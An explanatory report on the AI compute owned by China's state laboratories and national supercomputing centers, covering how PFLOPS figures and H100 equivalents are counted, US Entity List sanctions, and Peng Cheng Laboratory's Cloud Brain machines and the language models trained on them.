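# AI compute held by China's state laboratories and national supercomputing centers

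## Who owns the machines, and how AI compute is counted

China's state laboratories and national supercomputing centers are publicly funded research bodies that own several of the country's best-known computers. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has a series of machines called Cloud Brain. The National Supercomputing Center in the same city houses LineShine, which in June 2026 ranked first on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Some of these machines are built to simulate weather, molecules or airflow, others to train and run artificial intelligence, and a few recent ones do both.

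AI compute is the capacity to do the arithmetic that AI models need, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, which are chips designed for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Chinese reports count accelerators as "cards" and give a machine's speed in "P", short for PFLOPS, a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. One EFLOPS is 1,000P. Two figures in P often aren't comparable, because they may refer to different kinds of arithmetic or one may include chips that haven't been delivered yet.

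### Four kinds of owner

State laboratories are research institutions that the central or a provincial government founds and mainly pays for. The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Its director is Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Although local governments founded it, the laboratory describes its work as part of a "whole-of-nation" effort on key technologies, and it pools staff, money and machines from government, universities and companies. It also lends out its computers. Huawei and Baidu have both trained language models with the help of its Cloud Brain system, according to MERICS's short profile *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*. Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, Shanghai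 AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are broadly similar institutions.

A national supercomputing center, by contrast, runs a large machine and offers time on it, mainly to scientists and industry. The Ministry of Science and Technology approves each center, and a city, province or university usually builds and runs it. The ministry approved the first, in Tianjin, in May 2009. Centers in Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi followed over the next decade, according to Xinhua's *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019). The ministry approved construction of the seventh, in Zhengzhou, in April 2019 and later accepted the finished center into the national series, according to Zhengzhou University's *Zhengzhou National Super-computing Center officially approved* (2021). The ministry may have admitted others since.

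Direction of the centers is split among more bodies than the word "national" suggests. Zhengzhou University did most of the work of building the Zhengzhou center. According to Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center*, the Guangzhou center was founded with the ministry's support by the provincial government, the city government, Sun Yat-sen University and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university that designs the Tianhe supercomputers. The Shenzhen center's director, Lu Yutong, is also a professor at Sun Yat-sen University and LineShine's chief designer, according to the Guangdong High Performance Computing Society's *重磅登顶全球 TOP500* (2026). Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) credits the Shenzhen center and a company, Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center Co. Ltd., with designing and building LineShine together with partners.

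State telecom operators and city AI computing centers (智算中心) form a separate, more commercial group. An AI computing center is a data center of accelerators that rents capacity to many users. MERICS found that by March 2023 more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning one. The center in Jinan opened in March 2025 with 1,000P, and Beijing's public AI computing platform passed 10,000P that year, according to Huanqiu's *算力全球第二,数字中国建设基座更稳固* (2025). Jinan also has a national supercomputing center with a similar name. China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom sell AI compute nationwide through their cloud businesses. Ownership is often mixed, since private firms such as Alibaba and SenseTime led many of the city projects.

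Private firms, the last group, buy accelerators for their own models and rent out part of the capacity. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, lists Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent alongside China Telecom and China Mobile among the largest sellers of AI computing services in its survey *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026).

A laboratory can also have access to machines it doesn't own. Peng Cheng Laboratory leads a project with Huawei called the China Computing Net, a grid that links AI computing centers, data centers and supercomputers around the country so that users can buy computing much as they buy electricity. The grid's capacity can be far larger than that of the laboratory's own machines, and adding the two together would count other organizations' machines as the laboratory's.

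### Precision, and what a TOP500 rank measures

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. FP64, or 64-bit floating point, keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, while FP16 keeps about three. INT8 can represent only 256 different whole numbers, which software rescales to stand for other values.

Using fewer bits per number allows smaller circuits and leaves less data to move, so the same chip can perform more operations per second. An H100's peak is about 67 trillion operations per second in FP64, about 989 trillion in FP16 and about 1,979 trillion in INT8. A figure in P without a stated precision could therefore be off by a factor of two, or of nearly thirty.

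Scientific computing mostly needs the slow, high-precision end of this scale. A simulation may repeat a calculation over millions of steps, each starting from the result of the last, and small rounding errors can grow until the answer is worthless. CAICT describes scientific computing and simulation as extremely dependent on FP64. Training a neural network tolerates lower precision. It makes many small corrections to the model, each estimated from a random sample of the data, and the rounding error is usually small compared with the sampling noise. Engineers keep a few sensitive sums in 32 bits and do most of the multiplication in 16 or 8.

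The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed at FP64. Its benchmark, Linpack, times a machine while it solves a very large system of linear equations, and the organizers have published the results twice a year since 1993. *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), from Japan's science ministry (MEXT), describes other rankings, including HPCG, which comes closer to the behavior of real scientific applications, and HPL-MxP, which measures speed at the half precision (16-bit) used in AI. A high place on the TOP500 shows that a machine is fast and that thousands of its processors can work together on one problem, but it doesn't give the machine's speed at 16 bits.

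A 1,000P AI computing center built from H100s would have an FP64 peak of roughly 70 PFLOPS or slightly less, compared with 101 PFLOPS for Tianhe-2A, a Guangzhou supercomputer whose current form dates from 2018. But the AI center would be far faster at training a language model, because Tianhe-2A's processors lack circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic and so gain much less than H100s from dropping to 16 bits.

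The TOP500 ranks machines by measured speed, whereas AI computing centers normally advertise theoretical peak speed, which is the speed of one chip multiplied by the number of chips. The TOP500 lists both figures for Tianhe-2A, at 61 PFLOPS measured and 101 PFLOPS peak.

Official statistics have the same weakness. Huanqiu put China's AI compute at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure for a year later as 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS. That would be an almost eighteenfold increase in a year for which forecasters had expected growth of a little over 40 percent. China bought and made many chips in 2025, but most of the increase more likely comes from a change in how compute was measured, probably from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds.

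### Converting P into H100 equivalents

Because Chinese machines use many different chips, it helps to restate their speed as a number of H100s. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the quantity of compute with the same peak speed as one H100 at a stated precision. At 16 bits the conversion is

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{peak PFLOPS at 16 bits} \times 1{,}000}{989}$$

so 1,000P is about 1,000 H100e and 10,000P about 10,100. The 989 TFLOPS in the divisor is the "dense" peak. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when half the entries in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern, and dividing by that one would halve every result.

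*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, follows the research group Epoch AI in dividing a chip's 8-bit speed, rather than its 16-bit speed, by the H100's. The two methods give the same result for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but different results for chips that gain more or less speed.

Converting to H100 equivalents (H100e) also avoids treating all cards as alike. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B cards as about 202,000 H100e, or roughly a third of an H100 per card, and 650,000 of the newer 910C as about 499,000 H100e, or roughly three quarters per card. Chinese announcements often describe "ten-thousand-card" clusters. A cluster of that size is equivalent to about 3,400 H100e if it uses 910Bs and about 7,700 if it uses 910Cs.

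An H100e figure measures only peak arithmetic speed, and a chip is idle much of the time because data has not yet reached it. Faster memory reduces part of that delay. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. ChinaTalk rates it as arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model to users, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e.

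Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of accelerators, which must exchange results at every step and sit idle when the links between them are slow. The H800, another of Nvidia's chips for China, had roughly the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slower links to other chips. ChinaTalk counts each H800 as one full H100e. Chinese manufacturers have worked hard to overcome slow links by building supernodes, groups of tens to thousands of accelerators connected fast enough to work as one machine.

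Software matters as much, though it is less visible. Most AI code was developed on Nvidia's CUDA platform, and moving a model to another maker's chips can require rewriting large parts of its code. CAICT lists the cost of these moves among the industry's main difficulties. ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Chinese accelerators reach their advertised speeds in practice.

All these losses lower utilization, the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. On a well-tuned cluster it is often between 30 and 50 percent, so a 10,000P machine might deliver 4,000P of useful work. Breakdowns reduce output further, and they become more frequent as clusters grow. In its *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and institutes to build a platform on which a cluster of more than 10,000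 cards could train stably for at least 30 days, with at least 95 percent of the time spent on effective training. The deadline was 2026. A government doesn't usually offer support for something its data centers already do routinely, so the target suggests that long, unbroken runs at that scale were still difficult in early 2025.

### Planned, installed and running capacity

Planned capacity is what a government, laboratory or company has announced or put out to tender. Installed capacity is the chips already in racks. Running capacity is the part available to users. A project may take years to go from planned to running, and some never do.

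Figures for Chinese computing centers often combine projects at different stages. MERICS's count of more than 30 cities, for instance, includes centers that were under construction or only planned. The head of the National Data Administration later warned local governments against "blind" building. Large machines also arrive in stages. The Zhengzhou node of the national supercomputing internet, a network for sharing computing capacity, began trial operation on February 5, 2026 with over 30,000 Chinese accelerators and reached 60,000 on April 14, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). Accurate reports on the same machine from March and May could therefore differ by a factor of two.

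Installed machines can also stand idle. Yang, in *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁*, an article for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, wrote that many supercomputing and AI computing centers had unused capacity even while industry complained of a shortage. The capacity was in the wrong place for the demand, or users' software did not fit the hardware. In Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026), an executive at a subsidiary of Sugon, a server maker involved in the Zhengzhou node, said that scheduling jobs across centers had raised the use of the network's resources from under 50 percent to full load. The "full load" claim deserves some caution because it comes from a supplier describing its own project. The starting figure of under 50 percent is more believable because it doesn't flatter anyone. The statement concerns occupancy, the share of equipment in use at all, and a fully occupied cluster can still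 have poor utilization.

For years, outsiders were unsure which supercomputers China had installed, because entry to the TOP500 is voluntary and Chinese centers stopped submitting their new flagship machines. The newest Guangzhou system on the list remained Tianhe-2A, which fell from fourth place in 2019 to 31st in June 2025 as other countries' machines overtook it. In 2026, LineShine became the first Chinese machine to top the list in nine years.

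The US government believed that Chinese supercomputing had continued to advance during that gap, although it appeared from the list to have stalled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) sanctioned four companies for helping to develop Chinese exascale supercomputers, which reach at least one EFLOPS, about sixteen times Tianhe-2A's measured speed. The usual explanation for the centers' silence is that they wanted to avoid further sanctions. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Whatever the reason, the TOP500 lists from those years give a lower bound on China's supercomputing capacity, and estimates of the unlisted machines must rely on research papers, conference talks and officials' remarks.

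### The US Entity List

The Entity List is a US register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive goods covered by American export rules. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. All seven supercomputing centers named above and two of the laboratories are on the list.

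| Organization | Listed from | License policy in the listing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing centers in Tianjin, Changsha and Guangzhou; NUDT | February 18, 2015 | Case-by-case review |
| Supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | April 8, 2021 | Presumption of denial |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | January 6, 2025 | Presumption of denial |
| BAAI | March 25, 2025 | Presumption of denial, extended to certain foreign-made goods |

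The first listing concerned two specific machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which NUDT had built with American processors and circuit boards. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the committee wrote that both "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The second listing had broader grounds. In the bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the committee accused the four remaining centers of supporting China's military, its military modernization or its programs for weapons of mass destruction, without saying which center had done what. The same rule covered three chip designers, including Sunway Microelectronics and Phytium, from which a center might have bought Chinese substitutes for American processors. The centers also do plenty of civilian work, including the genome mapping and weather forecasting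 mentioned in the South China Morning Post's *China’s blacklisted supercomputer organisations*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) lists Peng Cheng Laboratory in a group of seven Chinese organizations. The committee cited their purchases and attempted purchases of American goods to support military modernization, and their ties to work such as the development of hypersonic weapons. It made the charge against the group as a whole, so it is unclear how much of it applies to the laboratory. The committee's case against BAAI was instead that it and a related company had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes.

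These listings largely explain why the state's machines run on Chinese chips. The general US controls on AI accelerators, introduced in October 2022, still allowed sales of weaker models. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese buyers legally acquired about 116,000 H800s and nearly 1.5 million H20s before H20 sales stopped in April 2025. Unlisted companies could buy these chips freely, but listed supercomputing centers needed a license, and since 2021 four of the seven had to expect a refusal.

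The explanation fits the centers better than the laboratories. By 2018, three years after the first listing, Tianhe-2A paired Intel processors with Matrix-2000 accelerators designed by NUDT itself. Peng Cheng Laboratory was helping Huawei develop its PanGu language models on Ascend 910 chips well before January 2025. No sanction aimed at the laboratory forced it to use those chips. It had a partner that made accelerators and a mission to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Its first two Cloud Brain machines also date from before January 2025.

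## Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain I and II

Peng Cheng Laboratory is officially an institute for network communications. Its notice for a joint doctoral program with Chinese universities, *鹏城实验室与高校联合培养博士研究生国家专项计划*, lists mobile, optical, deep-space and underwater communications among its subjects, alongside the Cloud Brain computers. According to the notice, the central authorities approved the laboratory, and its staff includes 31 academicians. Gao Wen, the director, also works at Peking University and became known for his work on video compression.

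Part of the laboratory's work has military uses. According to MERICS, about 410 of the laboratory's scientists work in fields likely to support programs that combine civilian and military research. The laboratory also runs a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks and defenses, which MERICS says the People's Liberation Army probably uses for offensive exercises.

### From 100P to 1,000P

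Cloud Brain I reached 100P by 2019. It is usually described as a cluster of Nvidia GPUs, although Huawei and the laboratory did not say which chip it used when they announced its successor. Nvidia's V100, the standard training chip of the time, had a 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOPS, so reaching 100P would have taken 800 V100s.

Huawei and the laboratory launched the first phase of Cloud Brain II in late 2019, according to Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*. Huawei had released the Atlas 900, a ready-made cluster of its Ascend 910 accelerators and Kunpeng processors, only that September, so the laboratory was a very early customer. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) described a plan to reach 1,000P in 2020 with four Atlas 900 clusters on a site of about 3,000 square meters in Shenzhen's Nanshan district. Trial operation began that October, as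 Shenzhen Daily's *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings* (2020) reported. This was about a year after the announcement, which is quick for a Chinese computing project.

The finished machine has 4,096 Ascend 910 chips. Gao, in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides with results from June 2021, gives each chip's FP16 peak as 256 TFLOPS. Huawei's researchers used the same figure in *PanGu-π* (2023), where they refer to the chip by its later name, the Ascend 910A. The total is

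$$4{,}096 \times 256\ \text{TFLOPS} = 1{,}048{,}576\ \text{TFLOPS} \approx 1{,}049\ \text{PFLOPS}$$

so the advertised 1,000P is correct, and even slightly low, as a theoretical peak at 16 bits. It equals about 1,060 H100e. Some descriptions give 2 EOPS, which is the same machine's peak for INT8 arithmetic. At a maximum of 310 watts per chip, the accelerators alone would draw about 1.3 megawatts.

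Cloud Brain II is poorly suited to conventional simulation. Its 2,048 general-purpose Kunpeng processors each provide at least 0.49 TFLOPS, for a total of at least about 1 PFLOPS. Shenzhen Daily presented the machine's 1,000 PFLOPS target alongside the international race to build an exascale supercomputer, but Cloud Brain II reaches that speed only in FP16, while exascale machines reach it in FP64.

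The newspaper also called Cloud Brain II the world's largest AI computing platform, which was probably wrong. Microsoft had announced a machine with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI in May 2020. If these were V100s, the chips OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3, their combined peak was 1,250P. Still, a Chinese state laboratory owned a machine nearly as large as the one used for GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time. The laboratory has not come as close to matching the leading AI machines since.

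### Network and benchmarks

The laboratory changed Huawei's standard design. According to Gao's slides, each server has four Kunpeng processors instead of two x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. Each server holds eight Ascends, so the 4,096 chips fill 512 servers. The engineers raised each server's data connection from two 25-gigabit links to two 100-gigabit links and added 48 switches. The added switches removed a bottleneck in the original design, where the upper layer of the network could carry only half the traffic that the servers could send at once.

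In November 2020 the machine placed first on the IO500, a ranking of storage systems, with a score more than four times that of the previous year's winner. The benchmark measures how fast a system reads, writes and catalogs files and includes no AI arithmetic, so the result is mainly evidence of good storage and networking.

MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of a fixed model to a fixed accuracy, is more relevant. In the June 2021 results, according to Gao's slides, the laboratory trained the image classifier ResNet-50 in 0.65 minutes with 1,024 Ascend 910s, and Nvidia took 0.58 minutes with 1,024 A100s. The laboratory's cluster therefore ran at 89 percent of the speed of Nvidia's. An Ascend 910 has 82 percent of an A100's peak speed, so the laboratory used a slightly larger share of its chips' peak speed on this task than Nvidia did.

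Gao's second comparison is weaker. The laboratory trained BERT, an early language model, in 2.69 minutes on 256 Ascends, and he ranked this first among systems of that size. But the Nvidia times he compared it with, 3.36 minutes for A100s and 3.77 for V100s, came from the benchmark's previous round, and Nvidia had improved its software since. Both models are also tiny compared with the ones the laboratory was then training, and a run of a few minutes doesn't show whether a cluster can work for weeks without breaking down.

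### PanGu-α

PanGu-α was the machine's first large language model. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with 207 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It appeared 11 months after GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and was the largest Chinese language model at the time. The team, mainly from the laboratory, Huawei and Peking University, collected about 80TB of raw text and kept 1.1TB after cleaning.

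The model's parameters took up about 750GB, and an accelerator of that generation had only 30 to 40GB of memory. The team therefore split the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four and put each group on one server, where eight chips shared the matrices of each layer. One copy of the model occupied 128 chips, and 16 copies ran in parallel on different text, using 2,048 chips in total. Chips that share a matrix have to exchange data constantly, so they were placed in the same server, where the links are fastest. The 16 copies only need to combine their parameter updates once per training step, so they can use the slower links between racks.

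PanGu-α initially used half of Cloud Brain II. Midway through, the team dropped to 1,024 chips, a quarter of the machine, to free the others for different experiments. *鹏程·盘古* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022), a later summary of the project, reported that the training method scaled efficiently to all 4,096 of the machine's processors.

The amount of text used to train the model is uncertain. The published schedule has 260,000 steps, which at their batch sizes and text lengths come to about 409 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The paper's list of data sources, with the number of passes through each, gives about 318 billion. Both figures assume that the team completed the schedule, so the real total may be lower. Zeng and colleagues considered the model under-trained because its error was still falling when they stopped.

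The April 2021 paper does not report what share of peak speed the run reached. If the 409 billion tokens are right, the run would have taken roughly 30 to 50 days at 30 to 50 percent of peak. That would fit easily between the machine's start in October 2020 and the paper's publication.

Larger versions of PanGu predicted unseen text better. The full model had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 15.59, compared with 17.69 for the version with 13 billion parameters and 19.33 for the one with 2.6 billion. But the team ran its broad set of language tasks only on the two smaller versions. In Gao's slides, the 2.6-billion version did better than CPM, a BAAI model of equal size, on 11 of 16 tasks with no worked examples in the prompt, and on 13 with several. This is some evidence of the effect of the data and training method, but little evidence of the benefit of using 207 billion parameters.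 According to *Psy-LLM* (2023), a paper on AI counseling, PanGu also took first place on CLUE, a benchmark of Chinese language understanding.

Sources disagree about access to PanGu. Gao presented it as the first model of its kind with open code, parameters and training data, whereas *Psy-LLM* listed the 200-billion-parameter version as closed in July 2023. Peng Cheng Laboratory later listed it as open source in its code repository.

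### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Baidu, China's largest search company, was the next major user. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with 260 billion parameters that Baidu and the laboratory developed together. They trained it on up to 1,920 Ascends at the laboratory and on V100s in Baidu's own data centers. Cloud Brain II therefore did only part of the training, and its share is unclear. The main training corpus was 4TB of Chinese text, but there is no published count of the tokens used.

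The paper describes in most detail the early difficulties with the Ascend chips. Baidu had developed its software on Nvidia chips. On the Ascends, small layers spent too much time waiting for each calculation to start, and sentences of varying length slowed the chips down. The engineers padded the data to fixed sizes and redistributed the layers. With the new layout, 1,920 chips ran 2.17 times as fast as 1,568 chips had under the old one, so each chip did about 77 percent more work with no change to the hardware.

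Sun and colleagues also reported 91.7 percent weak scaling, meaning that speed per chip fell by only about 8 percent when they enlarged the cluster and the workload together. This is a good result for the network, but it doesn't measure utilization, because a cluster can scale almost perfectly while every chip runs far below its peak.

Titan beat the best earlier results on 68 language datasets before its training was finished, and it was the largest Chinese model of its type. Abroad, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. By parameter count, the usual measure in 2021, Titan was among the leading models but not the largest.

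### Pengcheng Mind

The laboratory's own successor to PanGu-α, Pengcheng Mind (鹏城·脑海), followed in 2023. It has 201 billion parameters, with a smaller version at 7 billion. When the model had processed 1 trillion tokens, the laboratory published its training layout, which had 48 copies of the model, each divided into 18 groups of layers with four chips per group. The total of 3,456 chips equals 84 percent of those in Cloud Brain II. The laboratory credits the national computing grid it leads with Huawei, but the type and number of chips suggest the training used Cloud Brain II. The laboratory released the model to applicants at 1.5 trillion tokens and continued training it.

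A standard approximation allows a comparison with other models of the period. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections:

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The figures for Tsinghua University's GLM-130B and a Beijing start-up's Baichuan 2 are based on the model sizes and token counts in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023).

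| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (10²³) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| PanGu-α, if the schedule was completed | 2021 | 207 billion | 318–409 billion | 3.9–5.1 | 1.5–2.0 |
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Baichuan 2 (13B) | 2023 | 13 billion | 2.6 trillion | 2.0 | 200 |
| Pengcheng Mind, at 1.5 trillion tokens | 2023 | 201 billion | 1.5 trillion | 18 | 7.5 |

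By this estimate, training Pengcheng Mind took almost six times as much computation as training GPT-3 and about nine times as much as training Baichuan 2. On 3,456 chips at 30 to 50 percent utilization, the run would have lasted about seven to eleven weeks. The run is the best evidence that Cloud Brain II could sustain long training on most of its chips, though the laboratory hasn't published the speed it achieved or how often the run broke down.

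The laboratory followed an older practice of training a larger model on less data. DeepMind researchers had found in 2022 that a given amount of training compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. With the same compute, the laboratory could have trained a model of about 120 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens, and it would probably have been better. The smaller model would also have taken less compute to run. Pengcheng Mind needs 16 Ascends to answer a question, whereas the 7-billion-parameter version runs on one.

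Its repository contains no benchmark scores, so it can't be reliably ranked against Baichuan 2 or Alibaba's Qwen. Neither the model nor the laboratory featured much in the competition among Chinese chatbots that began that year. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already taken around 200 × 10²³ operations to train, about eleven times the figure for Pengcheng Mind.

### What the laboratory has trained since

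The laboratory's more recent language models are much smaller. In December 2025, it and Tsinghua University released Kaiyuan-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Pengcheng Mind. The team trained it on Ascend 910A clusters and published the data, code and parameters (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report*). The model was meant to show how a group with little compute can choose and order its training data well. It clearly beat Google's Gemma 2 2B in Chinese, mathematics and programming and came close to Qwen2-1.5B overall, though both of those models were more than a year old by then.

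The report also shows that the 910A is dated. Luo and colleagues compare it to the V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, because both support only FP16 for fast training. The largest number FP16 can hold is 65,504. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, some values inside the network had passed 10,000 after a trillion tokens and were still growing. Training software prevents overflow by scaling all the numbers down, but then the smallest corrections round to zero, and learning deteriorates or fails. Newer accelerators avoid the problem with BF16, another 16-bit format, which has less precision but a far wider range. To work around this weakness in the chip, the Kaiyuan team had to change the model itself. They added extra normalization steps and capped certain values, which worked.

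Huawei has continued to use the Pangu name on its own. In October 2025 it released openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B, which was trained on Ascend chips, according to 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), a post on Huawei's developer site. The model has 718 billion parameters but uses only 39 billion for each token. Nothing links its training to Cloud Brain II.

Cloud Brain II has had many smaller uses. Gao's slides list models for images, translation and network analysis. In 2023 the laboratory opened a research platform on the machine for satellite images and astronomy (*PengCheng unveiled Nebula System to support international big science projects*, 2023). MERICS reported in 2025 that Cloud Brain was running DeepSeek's R1 model on Chinese chips. The laboratory has also held a contest for its own staff to promote the use of Cloud Brain II. This suggests that researchers weren't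 queuing for time on the machine, though it doesn't prove that the machine stood idle.

Cloud Brain II is small by current standards. Huawei's 384-chip supernode fills 16 cabinets and has a peak of 307P, according to *深耕根技术 跃升智能化 华为重磅亮相2026世界智能产业博览会* (张, 2026). Four of these supernodes would exceed Cloud Brain II's peak. The laboratory's plans for large-scale training now depend on Cloud Brain III.

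### A template for Ascend

Cloud Brain II was also meant to make Huawei's Ascend accelerators usable by others. In 2020 the chips were fast, but their software was immature and few models ran on them. In the first half of 2021 the laboratory invited outside programmers to Shenzhen to port existing models to MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to the programming frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow. According to Gao, three rounds of this work produced more than 70 models, over 60 percent of all those ported to MindSpore's public collection. The PanGu-α team contributed to the same goal at a larger scale by releasing, as part of MindSpore, its methods for dividing a model among thousands of chips.

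On July 8, 2026, the Cloud Brain project won a first prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Award, with the laboratory as lead institution and Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University among its partners. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026) credits the project with leading the construction of 25 AI computing centers, including those in Beijing and Wuhan. It also says the project led iFlytek, China Mobile and others to build more than ten Ascend clusters of 10,000 cards each. According to the article, more than one million Ascend chips have shipped, and over half of China's large models have used the project's support.

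These claims are about a project whose full title includes "industrialization" and whose partners include Huawei, which makes and sells the chips. Huawei's involvement makes most of the claims plausible and some almost self-evident. Much less of what they describe can be attributed to the machine in Shenzhen.

The 25 centers are the strongest evidence that Cloud Brain II influenced later purchases. Wuhan's opened in 2021 with 100P of Ascend compute, soon after Cloud Brain II, and city officials choosing a supplier could point to the laboratory's machine as a working system ten times as large. The centers may also have used the laboratory's changes to the servers and network. But Huawei already had the Atlas 900 and was looking for customers before the laboratory bought it. Without Cloud Brain II, some of these cities would probably have bought Ascends anyway, perhaps later and with more trouble.

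Cloud Brain II accounts for 4,096 of the million chips, or 0.4 percent. If all 25 centers were as large as Cloud Brain II, which is a generous assumption, they would hold about 102,000 chips, and ten clusters of 10,000 cards would add another 100,000. Together, these would account for around a fifth of the total. Most of the rest must have gone to buyers the newspaper doesn't connect with the project.

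The total is believable. ChinaTalk counts 1.25 million 910Bs and 910Cs, both later designs than the chip in Cloud Brain II. Their sales grew after the US export controls of October 2022 left many buyers short of Nvidia's best chips. The laboratory's early software work probably made switching to these chips easier, but it can't have caused the shortage that drove the switch.

The claim about China's large models is too vague to test. The newspaper names iFlytek's Spark and China Mobile's Jiutian, but "full-chain support" could mean anything from training time on Cloud Brain II to the use of software that the project helped write. Cloud Brain II has 1,000P shared among all its users, so it can't have supplied most of the compute for more than a few of the models.

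## Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain III

Cloud Brain III (鹏城云脑Ⅲ) is the laboratory's first new large AI machine since 2020. Its first 10,000P, almost ten times the speed of Cloud Brain II, began trial operation in October 2026. The full plan is for 16,000P.

### From announcement to trial operation

Gao Wen announced Cloud Brain III at a forum at Peking University in November 2023. It would use a new Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910C, and reach up to 16,000P, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). Gao said it would probably be the largest AI computing platform in the world. The laboratory expected to open it in late 2024 or early 2025, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*, a summary of Caixin's report. Gao also confirmed that Cloud Brain I used Nvidia chips and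 said it ran at 120P.

The first part came 18 months to two years late. 10,000P of Chinese-made compute went into trial operation at a conference in Shenzhen on October 15 and 16, 2026, according to 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), a short item from a website on infrastructure investment. Construction continues while the first users work on the machine. The item reads like an organizer's announcement and gives no benchmark result, so the 10,000P is best treated as a theoretical peak. The other 6,000P is still planned capacity, although some of it may already be installed.

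In June, ITBear科技资讯's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”登顶IO500全球榜单 刷新世界纪录引领智算新阶段* reported that the project was in final testing and would be in full use by the end of the year. This is doubtful, because ITBear aggregates other outlets' news and the agency report it closely follows contains no such statement.

Gao's prediction about the machine's rank was out of date before the planned opening. By September 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a cluster of 100,000 H100s that was about six times as fast as the planned Cloud Brain III. Another cluster in Shenzhen, also built entirely on Chinese technology, is larger than the part of Cloud Brain III now running. It reached 14,000P in March 2026, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*.

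The claim has since become narrower. A 2026 report by the Chinese financial news agency CLS, *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首*, describes the finished machine as the country's largest single "major science facility" for research on trillion-parameter models. Chinese officials use that term for publicly funded installations such as telescopes and particle accelerators, so the claim could be true even if several commercial data centers are larger.

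### Approval, site and the delay

Cloud Brain III is Shenzhen's only entry on the national list of major science facilities for the 2021–2025 plan, according to CLS. The central government and the host region usually share the cost of such facilities, and each project must pass several rounds of central approval before construction starts.

The approvals were probably incomplete when Gao gave his dates. Huanqiu's *深圳市光明区:加速推进世界一流科学城建设*, an article on the first five years of Shenzhen's Guangming district, reports that the feasibility study was still being refined. The district opened in September 2018, so the article dates from about September 2023, two months before Gao's announcement. Approval of the detailed design and budget normally comes after the feasibility study, so an opening in late 2024 would have required unusual speed.

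The building work also ran late into the project. The Shenzhen city government's list of major projects for 2025 (*深圳市2025年重大项目清单*) includes Cloud Brain, and so does its 2026 list. The 2026 list has a separate entry for civil works, which the laboratory shares with the company developing Guangming Science City, a research district in the north of Shenzhen. The permanent site is therefore almost certainly in Guangming Science City. The first 10,000P may be in a finished part of that site or in temporary space elsewhere.

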